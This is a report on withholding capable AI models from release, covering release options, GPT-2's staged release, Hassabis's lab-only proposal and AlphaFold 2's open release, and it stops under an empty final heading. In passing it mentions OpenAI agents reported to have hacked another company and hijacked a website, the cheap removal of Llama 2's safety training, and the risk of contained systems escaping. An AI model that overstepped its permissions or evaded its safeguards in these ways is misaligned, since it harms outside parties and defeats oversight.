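# Withholding powerful AI models from public release, and the case for laboratory-only scientific use

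## What it means to withhold a model

To withhold an AI model is to keep it from the general public after training it. A developer can withhold a model completely, allowing only its own staff to use it, or partly, allowing a chosen group of outsiders to use it under supervision. The question of who may use a model predates the present generation of models, but it became practical in 2026, when developers began to announce general-purpose models (models that can do many unrelated tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots) that they would not release. Anthropic gave selected defenders of computer systems access to one of these, Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI published the mathematical results of another but did not give outsiders access to the model.

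Some researchers and developers want highly capable AI to stay inside research settings, where its makers would apply it to chosen scientific problems, as Google's laboratory DeepMind applied AlphaFold to protein structure. Others argue that wide access leads to more scientific research, better defence and a fairer distribution of power. Both sides can cite AlphaFold, because DeepMind developed it privately and then released it openly.

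### From closed to open

A trained model is essentially a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it. Release methods differ mainly in whether the file leaves the developer's servers and, if it doesn't, whom the developer allows to use the model.

The most restrictive course is internal-only use. Only the developer's staff can use the model, only the developer can monitor how they use it, and the developer can withdraw it by switching it off. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gave Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as examples, and noted that in the extreme case only a small group inside the company knows the system exists. The drawback is that outsiders cannot study the model, and they see only the samples the developer picks.

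Under vetted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and approved people or organisations use it remotely. The developer can log their requests and close one account or the whole service. OpenAI first offered its language model GPT-3 this way. Vetting is imperfect, since an approved user can share a password or a screen with someone the developer turned down.

Hosted public access lets anyone who signs up use the model without vetting, as with ChatGPT. The developer can still see how people use the model, ban users or retire the model. It has to rely on safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) to stop harmful use. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself, because users can get round the safeguards of hosted models too. They also point out that researchers cannot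 repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has retired.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them. The developer does not by default see what people do with the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer can ask the sites that distribute them to stop, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The developer's lack of control also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to a supplier, and researchers can examine the model's internals or run studies that a hosted model's filters would block, such as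 simulations of how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

Solaiman's scale is finer than these four options, with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. More open levels let outsiders audit more but give the developer less control. Staged release is really a movement along the scale, because the developer releases a system in steps with a review between them. It works only while the developer controls the later steps. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a time before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

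*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why publishing only part of a model tends not to give a developer the same control. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing it gives people both, while hosting it lets them use the tool without getting the information. Partial publication cannot permit only good uses, because a user has either too little information to run the software or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a replacement for that code online had the whole chatbot.

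Shevlane calls the alternative structured access, a controlled interaction between user and system. It needs rules on who may use the system and for what purpose. It also needs barriers to modification and copying, since a rule about use does little if the user can build a version without it. Shevlane answers the objection that this centralises power in technology companies by saying that governments or other bodies could decide on access. This is a possible arrangement and doesn't describe how developers grant access.

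### What to build, and whom to give it to

Toh and Jain argue that the debate over open and closed models conflates the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) separate the two in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They list structured access and limits on open release as ways to stop dangerous models from spreading, and they separately discuss Aguirre's plan to prevent anyone from building AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than humans.

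Developers building AI for science often choose between a narrow system for one task, such as predicting protein structures, and a general-purpose model. Either kind can be strong or weak, and developers can release or withhold either.

| | Restricted | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | Google's celebrity face recognition, a cloud feature that only approved customers can use | AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released openly |
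| **General-purpose model** | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic lent to selected defenders | Llama 2, whose weights Meta let the public download |

How narrow a model is and who has access to it are separate questions, so an argument for one row of the table does not support a particular column. AlphaFold is good evidence of what a narrow system can do for a science, but DeepMind shared it, so its success cannot show that science does better under restriction. A developer that keeps a general model in the laboratory and uses it for mathematics has restricted access to the model without narrowing what it can do. The staff still have all its other capabilities, and so would anyone who stole the weights.

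### What withholding has to be measured against

How much a restriction achieves depends on how else people could get the capability. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people by any route, and the Stable Diffusion leak is a simple case. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the routes: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training a new model on the answers of the old one), access bought through intermediaries, and comparable releases by foreign or rival developers. An actor who succeeds by one of these routes has a substitute, which is another model or method that gives much the same capability. A substitute has to match only the capability that matters, so a rival model might replace a withheld one for finding flaws in software and still be no use for breaking into a network unaided.

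Commey models each route to a substitute as a random process with a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait by one route alone is 1/λ. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose a group would need four years on average to steal a substitute and two years to get one from a rival's release. The combined rate is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 per year, so the average wait is sixteen months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen it to two years, a gain of eight months. Real routes are not independent, since one leak can serve everybody at once, but the sum shows why closing a single route may add little delay. It also explains Commey's central worry that withholding delays only the people who lack other routes, and so can delay ordinary defenders more than well-funded attackers if the attackers find substitutes sooner.

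Uplift is how much a model improves a person's success at a task. If three in ten novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and four in ten complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those studies tested models that are now several generations old.

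Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already cause without it. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds next to none. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst next establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models, and then what defences (spam filters, laws, patches) already exist. The fourth step is to assess how much harm open models add. The last two are to consider how easily society could defend itself against that added harm, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

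Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. That second judgment, made in February 2024, explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using those tools to update their security practices, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. None of these assumptions can be taken for granted in 2026.

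The six steps alone are not enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps provide no way to weigh benefits against risks, leave out what society loses when a model is withheld, and cover only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### When publication helps attackers more

Releasing a model can help defenders as well as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that decide which effect is larger. Much depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from each other, and on whether they can absorb and apply it. Publication most helps those of middling ability, who can use the research but could not have produced it. The effect also depends on what is published, since a new idea mainly helps skilled groups,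 while finished weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

The same considerations apply to defenders, with three additions: how many more people will work on a solution once the research is public, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can spread. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders on all three counts. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates then carry it to every user. Publication helps defenders much less when the flaw is in a mechanical lock. In 2003 a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing nuclear weapon designs helps defenders even less, because knowing how to build a bomb hardly helps anyone protect themselves from one.

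Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse resembles flaws in physical locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from relying on voices to recognise each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the other benefits of publication, so a release that fails their test may still be worthwhile. The comparison with software also needs care when a model can itself find flaws. Disclosing one flaw shows the vendor what to fix, but releasing a flaw-finding model gives vendors and attackers the same tool, and the outcome depends on who uses it faster.

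Shevlane and Dafoe's approach partly conflicts with the idea of marginal risk. Researchers often defend a publication by arguing that it adds little to the existing literature, or that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their reason is clear when many developers release models in turn, because each release may add little to the one before it while the series as a whole can add a great deal.

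### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, gave the field its template for staged release. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the trained model because it feared people would use it maliciously to produce plausible text in bulk, such as fake news, product reviews and comments. It released a version with 124 million parameters (individual weights) instead of the full 1.5 billion. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted a policy of staged release only in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed in August. OpenAI explained in its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that the intervals were meant to give time to analyse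 risks and benefits as the models grew. It released the full weights on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, and Synced reported the release that day in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues then announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had built, at Brown University, their own version of the largest model, and they published its weights before OpenAI did. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students who wanted to show that a malicious actor could do the same.

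Many academics thought from the start that the danger was exaggerated. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) recorded a largely negative reaction among language researchers, some of whom accused OpenAI of withholding the model to attract media attention. EFF, the American digital-rights group, left open whether the decision was right but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others defended the decision, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that weighing possible misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

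When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence does not show whether the danger was exaggerated or the delay worked, because either would have left little misuse to find. In OpenAI's survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version public since August. OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. By that measure, the August version already had nearly all of the persuasive power that had worried OpenAI in February.

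## Hassabis's proposal to keep general AI in the laboratory

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described a far longer restriction, under which general AI would have stayed in the laboratory for another decade or two while narrow systems were released. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold and was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he then became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and oversees Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) notes that Hassabis also still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

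### The plan as he described it

Hassabis's best-known remark dates from 2025, when he told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer". Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) reprints the passage, where he also mentions more work like AlphaFold and perhaps a cure for cancer. The journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in a filmed interview in 2026, and his reply is the fullest account he has given of the idea. Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO* includes a transcript.

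Hassabis told Abram that he would have liked developers to approach the last stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with mental abilities comparable to a person's, slowly and by the scientific method. The best scientists would have worked together in "a kind of CERN-like effort", after the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly, and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might take ten or even twenty years longer. The public would not have had to wait that long for the benefits, because developers would have used the general methods they were working out for AGI to build specialised systems that produced cures for diseases, new energy sources and new materials.

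He had said much the same in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *The future of intelligence* (2025). In the transcript in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, he imagined the narrow systems being "released to the world just like we did with AlphaFold", so he would have restricted only the general ones.

Hassabis was describing what he had hoped would happen when he started out, and he does not now recommend it as a policy. He told Abram that it hadn't happened and that "we have to deal with the world as we find it". But some of his reasoning still applies to models that developers withhold today. To make the reasoning easier to assess, this report divides it into five premises.

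1. Narrow systems can deliver much of the benefit that people hope for from AI.
2. Developers can contain a general system while they study it.
3. Developers can share a general system's results without sharing the system.
4. Rival companies and countries would hold back too.
5. The safety gained is worth what the world loses by waiting.

Hassabis's proposal hardly depends on sharing a general system's results, because he would have released the narrow systems themselves. A company that keeps a general model in-house and uses it for science depends heavily on sharing its results. Both approaches fail if rivals do not hold back too.

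### How much narrow systems can deliver

AlphaFold is the main evidence for the proposal, and Hassabis told Abram that more than three million scientists now use it. He looks for what he calls root node problems, whose solution opens up a branch of research. His other candidates include nuclear fusion, better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor. DeepMind has been helping Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, control the hot plasma in its reactors, and helping Google's quantum computing team correct errors. Hassabis also said that AI had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 30%. AlphaFold and these other projects do not require a system that can also hold a conversation.

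Even a successful narrow system can be far from benefiting the public, as medicine shows. A drug takes about ten years to develop, Hassabis said, and only about one in ten gets through all the clinical stages. Knowing a protein's shape is a small part of the work. Chemists must also find the part of its surface that matters, design a compound that sticks to it, and check that the compound doesn't stick to any of the other 20,000 or so human proteins and cause side effects. Isomorphic is building systems for these steps and had 18 or 19 drug programmes at the time of the interview. Abram said she had struggled to find a drug she could now take that AlphaFold had sped up, and asked Hassabis for his favourite example. He chose a discovery in basic biology, the structure of the gateway into the cell nucleus, and said some drugs were in trials.

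Hassabis gave a reason for this slowness at a summit in Dublin in October 2026, according to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*. In physics, chemistry and biology, an AI system can suggest a hypothesis, but somebody still has to do the experiment. This gives the case for narrow systems some support, because if experiments set the pace, a general system would have to wait for them too, and the world would lose less by doing without it. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, and a general model has already produced striking work in their field, including OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The premise therefore looks stronger for biology than for mathematics.

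A fair test would have specialists in each field review the scientific results credited to AI and judge which kind of system produced each one, and whether a narrow system could have done it. For medicine they should count approved treatments, because predicting a protein's structure does not in itself cure anyone. Even a favourable outcome would apply only to science. Hassabis told Fry, the podcast's presenter, that he had always dreamed of an assistant that would help people in everyday life, which narrow systems like AlphaFold would not provide.

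General and narrow research are also hard to separate. AlphaFold combines transformers, the network design behind language models, with methods specific to proteins. Hassabis's plan allows for this, because general research would continue in the laboratory and supply the narrow projects with methods. But someone would then be building increasingly capable general systems throughout those ten or twenty years.

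### Whether a general system can be contained

Containment can fail if the system does things its developers did not permit or if somebody steals it. Hassabis told Abram that making sure more capable systems cannot get round their guardrails was "an incredibly hard technical challenge". By October 2026 there had been failures. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions OpenAI agents that hacked another company and hijacked a public website. Hassabis told his Dublin audience that such incidents had not been major but that the "systems are not healthy yet". He asked companies and governments to build secure sandboxes, closed computing environments for testing.

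Theft becomes a greater concern the longer the restriction lasts, because thieves have more time and the system becomes more valuable. A CERN-like collaboration would make theft harder to prevent, because staff at many institutions would have access to the system. However, more independent scientists could also notice if something was wrong. Hassabis did not say how he would balance these effects.

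The most useful evidence would be a yearly record of escapes and thefts while developers run such systems internally, and somebody other than the developers should keep it. Testers should also deliberately try to steal the weights or provoke an escape. Any failure would immediately count against the premise, but a clean record would support it less strongly, because it would come from systems weaker than the AGI that the plan is meant to contain.

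Hassabis told Abram that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have tried them, however good the in-house testing. If he is right, scientists working in a closed laboratory would understand each step less well than his plan assumes. A defender of the plan could reply that users mostly find everyday faults, and that nobody should release a very capable system to discover its dangerous behaviour.

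### Sharing the results alone

DeepMind's handling of protein structures is a good example of giving away answers on a large scale. Groups in the field usually set up a server where scientists submitted a protein sequence and later received a predicted structure. In a meeting in 2021, Hassabis worked out on his phone that DeepMind could skip the server and predict the structure of every known protein. He allowed ten seconds for each of about 200 million proteins, which would take one machine about 63 years, so 63 machines could finish in a year. DeepMind could then put the results in a free database.

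This worked because DeepMind could list every question in advance and each answer was small enough to store. Nobody can list all the questions that scientists might put to a general system, so the people who controlled it would have to choose which ones to answer. Hassabis pointed out that AlphaFold had been especially valuable to researchers with little money, such as those who study wheat or neglected tropical diseases. They did not have to persuade anyone at DeepMind that their proteins mattered, but they would have to make that case for their questions if a general system were kept in the laboratory.

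Some results are easy to use without the system that produced them. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a chemist can make a compound and test it. But Hassabis also said in Dublin that the new mathematics people develop on the way to a famous solution is sometimes worth more than the solution. A developer that published only answers could withhold the more valuable part, so the premise holds only if it also publishes its methods and reasoning. One could test the premise by comparing how quickly two groups of outside scientists verify the work and build on it, one with only the published results and the other with access to the system.

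### Why Google released Gemini, and whether rivals would wait

Hassabis's account of DeepMind's experience is the strongest evidence that no single laboratory could keep general AI back. Transformers, with some reinforcement learning (training by reward), were enough for a machine to handle language and abstract concepts, which researchers had expected to require perhaps one, two or three more breakthroughs. DeepMind and the other leading laboratories were experimenting with such systems. According to Financial Express, which quotes the Abram interview at length, DeepMind had the equivalent of ChatGPT when OpenAI launched it in 2022. DeepMind's researchers were so aware of their system's flaws, such as invented facts, that they did not realise how useful people would find it. Hassabis thinks OpenAI was surprised as well. ChatGPT's success then drew every developer into what he called a "ferocious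 commercial pressure race", with rivalry between the United States and China adding to the pressure.

On this account, DeepMind's earlier restraint is weak evidence about whether a laboratory can hold back under pressure, because its researchers did not know what they were giving up. Once they learned this from ChatGPT, Google competed, and Hassabis took charge of its consumer AI as well as its science. He told Fry that "we lost and gained something", and he sees advantages in the outcome, including faster progress, more money for research, and a public that can get used to AI in small steps.

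The pressure has not eased since. At a June 2026 event transcribed by Stanford GSB (2026), Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. In November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that for Google "being at the frontier is priority zero", according to Business Standard's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. His remark suggests that the laboratory Hassabis founded would not be the first to wait.

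A single international project would avoid the problem if every serious competitor joined it. CERN offers some hope as a precedent, but its member countries did not have to give up a profitable product to study particles together. Homeland Security News Wire makes a similar distinction between scientific and commercial rivals. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, it says, biologists kept research on the new DNA technologies from getting ahead of their understanding of the risks, whereas Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The article adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both want to dominate the market before they sell shares to the public, and that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that an agreement to slow down could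 be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

There is some evidence on the other side. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct", in a post that The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reproduces. But a company can agree in this way without giving anything up. Better evidence would be a company delaying a valuable model while a competitor went ahead, or an agreement that let outside inspectors confirm that all the parties had stopped.

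Hassabis's present proposals would require much less of rivals than his original plan did, and they all assume that developers will go on releasing general models. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for an American-led standards body that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. According to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026), the new body would decide which models count as frontier models and would coordinate tests with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would have to publish technical descriptions of their models, improve their computer security, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Río Negro's *Google respaldó una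 pausa en la inteligencia artificial* reports that safety audits would take place during a 30-day period before release. In Dublin he also suggested a defender-first window, in which defenders would use new models to repair software before the public could have them.

### What ten years of waiting might cost

If rivals did hold back, whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on how much it improved safety and what people lost in the meantime. The calculation below illustrates this trade-off, using assumed figures chosen for simplicity.

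Let a general system save B lives a year once it is in use, so that waiting d years costs B × d lives. Let L be the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and let Δp be the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Waiting saves more lives than it costs if

Δp × L > B × d.

If each year of delay leads to one million deaths, a ten-year delay leads to ten million. That is 0.125% of the eight billion people at stake, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.125 percentage points. On these figures, a delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4.8% would be worthwhile, but one that cut it only to 4.9% would not.

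| Assumptions | Break-even fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One million lives a year, ten years | 0.125 |
| The same, but narrow systems save half of those lives meanwhile | 0.0625 |
| One million lives a year, twenty years | 0.25 |
| Ten million lives a year, ten years | 1.25 |

The second row is closest to what Hassabis had in mind. If narrow systems deliver a share f of the benefit during the wait, the benefit lost by waiting falls to (1 − f) × B × d. The length of delay worth accepting therefore also depends on how much narrow systems can do.

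The sum uses the same benefit for every year, but the benefit of a new technology usually starts small and grows. A delay postpones all of that growth, so if the benefit levels off, a ten-year delay eventually loses ten years of benefit at the final level. Setting B to the modest gains of the first few years therefore underestimates the loss from waiting.

The choice of L matters at least as much. Eight billion covers only people alive now. Counting the future generations that would never exist lowers the break-even point a great deal, while assuming that many people would survive the catastrophe raises it. The calculation also leaves out non-fatal illness and poverty, and other disasters, such as pandemics, that a general system might help to prevent. It treats all lives alike, although the people who would die during the delay are mostly already ill or old, while the catastrophe would threaten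 everybody.

The delay also has to cause the fall in risk. Suppose a worldwide delay would lower the risk by one percentage point, eight times the break-even figure in the first row, and a delay by one company would not lower it at all. Then attempting a delay is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone joins is greater than one in eight. If a careful company loses influence by falling behind, its delay could raise the risk.

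No experiment can measure Δp directly, but researchers could look for signs of it by checking whether methods for controlling AI improve during a pause or mainly when there are more advanced models to study. In the second case, ten years of waiting would improve safety less than ten years of the slow, closely supervised building that Hassabis described.

### Other proposals for narrow or contained AI

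In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a different kind of system, a Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers were. Unlike AlphaFold, such a system could work across many sciences. Its safety is meant to come from having no goals of its own, whereas Hassabis's plan depends on confining AI to the laboratory and on the care of the people working there. Access would still matter, because a user could connect the system to a program that acted on its answers.

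The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), objects to Hassabis's goal of building AGI. Aguirre's proposed ban on AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than humans would still let developers make powerful tools that lack one of these properties. Hassabis would have used narrow systems to provide benefits until AGI was ready, whereas Aguirre proposes such tools as an alternative to AGI.

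Amodei's plan of September 2026 deals with the speed of AI development. Homeland Security News Wire describes three steps: independent safety reviewers inside the companies, common industry standards in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. Anthropic has committed to the first. The plan does not require developers to switch to narrow systems or to withhold general ones from the public. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the plan was too weak. In a reply quoted by The Tribune, he called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which he wants the United States and China to agree to by treaty.

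## AlphaFold 2: private development, open release

Hassabis's case for narrow systems rests largely on AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind developed it privately, showed in November 2020 that it worked, and released it openly the following July. The release was sudden and the system does one well-defined job, so economists have been able to study its effect on science in unusual detail.

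### The protein-structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so a chemist who knows its shape can look for a molecule that fits. In 1989, for example, researchers published the structure of an enzyme that HIV needs to replicate, and chemists used that structure to design molecules that block the enzyme. American regulators approved the first such drug, saquinavir, in 1995.

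Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment is slow. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, scientists have solved about 130,000 different structures by experiment and put them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, while sequence databases hold hundreds of millions of proteins.

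A computer cannot find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes. At 10<sup>13</sup> shapes a second, a search would take 10<sup>34</sup> seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods in a contest called CASP. Teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experimental results. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. The organisers had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

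### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user gives AlphaFold 2 a protein's amino-acid sequence. The program searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up so that each column shows which amino acid each organism has at that position. It can also look up known structures of similar proteins, but it does nearly as well without them, which is why it works on unfamiliar proteins.

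The related sequences contain clues to the shape. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 85 touch each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the one at position 12 bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the one at position 85 becomes smaller. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can use such a pair as evidence that the two positions are close in space, even though they are far apart on the chain.

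AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that keeps two tables of numbers. One represents the aligned sequences, and the other records, for every pair of positions in the protein, how the two probably lie relative to each other. In each of 48 blocks of calculation, the network uses one table to revise the other. It also compares pairs that share a position, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

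A second part of the network then builds the structure. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at one point, and moves and rotates them into place. The network takes the result as a new input and repeats the process a few times to refine the structure. The final output is the coordinates of the protein's atoms.

The program also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which helps users judge which parts of a prediction are reliable. These scores are informative but imperfect. Terwilliger and colleagues, cited by Hill and Stein, compared about 100 predictions with experimental structures and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids with very high scores were misplaced by a meaningful distance.

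DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank. Since the 1990s, scientists have had to deposit a structure there to publish it in a journal, so DeepMind's private project depended on decades of compulsory sharing by others.

AlphaFold 2 takes in protein sequences and outputs coordinates, so it can do little besides predict structures. It cannot write text, carry out instructions or plan an experiment. Its predictions do not show what a protein does or whether a drug that binds to it would be safe. It usually predicts a protein's default shape, although many proteins change shape when they bind to something.

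Researchers who have the code can extend it, but this takes additional work. Outside developers made ColabFold, a version that runs on less powerful hardware, and others have adapted the methods to design new proteins. These systems are still narrow, but designing proteins raises different safety questions from predicting the shapes of existing ones.

### From the contest to the open release

DeepMind began to consider the risks of sharing AlphaFold 2 while it was preparing for the 2020 contest. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release*, describe how the company consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The company was cautious at first, but the specialists persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many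 practical obstacles would remain. Many of the specialists also argued that free and widespread access would bring the greatest benefit.

During the consultation, the specialists also convinced DeepMind to publish predictions with low confidence scores, clearly labeled, which it had considered leaving out. They urged the company to offer direct help to researchers in poorly funded fields, such as neglected tropical diseases. DeepMind's internal review committee then endorsed the release. All this comes from the company's own account.

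For about eight months after the contest, outsiders knew how well AlphaFold 2 worked but could not run it. A rival group led by David Baker at the University of Washington used DeepMind's public descriptions of its approach to build a system called RoseTTAFold, which the group made public in June 2021. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much closer to it than earlier methods had been. The two groups' papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* on the same day in July. The timing suggests that DeepMind was under pressure to publish, but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues attribute the release to the advice they received and do not mention a competitor.

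| Date | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | The contest results, but not the system |
| July 2021 | The code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins |
| December 2021 | Another 560,000 predicted structures |
| July 2022 | More than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly every protein known to science |

The European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, hosts the predictions in a free database. DeepMind also set up a web page where anyone could enter a sequence and get a prediction without installing the code. A company spokesperson told TIME that the licences were irrevocable and allowed commercial use (*Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution*). DeepMind therefore could not have reversed the release if the specialists had turned out to be wrong.

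The database leaves out viral proteins, and sources disagree about why. Hassabis told reporters in 2022 that DeepMind had made adjustments after the risk assessment to be careful with viral proteins. The spokesperson later said that the company had excluded them for technical reasons. Hill and Stein say the reason was safety. The omission was a small obstacle, because anyone with a viral protein's sequence could run the open code on it.

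In September 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no misuse or harm. This is limited reassurance, since DeepMind cannot see what people do with code they have downloaded. The specialists' argument about practical obstacles is a better reason to think the release was safe, but it applies only to a system as narrow as AlphaFold 2. Hassabis warned reporters that "Open-sourcing isn't some sort of panacea" and that riskier systems might need other forms of access.

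### How many people use it

*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries had used the database by November 2025. More than a million of them were in low- and middle-income countries. Two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, had no training in structural biology when they began teaching themselves from online AlphaFold tutorials, and they have since published 15 research papers. The three million figure does not measure how much each person relied on the predictions, because someone who looked up one structure counts the same as someone who used the database every week.

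Citations give a better idea of scientific use. In November 2025, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson published a study of AlphaFold 2 in *AI in Science* for the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. They traced chains of citations up to three steps long, starting from the three main AlphaFold 2 papers. The summary of their report puts the total reach at 550,000 publications, but the counts later in the same document, about 41,000 direct citations and 640,000 indirect ones, add up to 681,000, the total given in the full version.

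Both totals greatly exceed the number of papers whose authors used AlphaFold. A medical paper can count because it cites a biology paper that mentions AlphaFold in passing. To separate use from mention, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson used software that classifies the purpose of each citation. These classifications were available for a little over a third of the publications. From this sample, they estimated that 68% of the papers citing AlphaFold 2 directly had used it as a method. That is about 28,000 papers, still a very large number for a single scientific tool.

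### What happened to the people who adopted it

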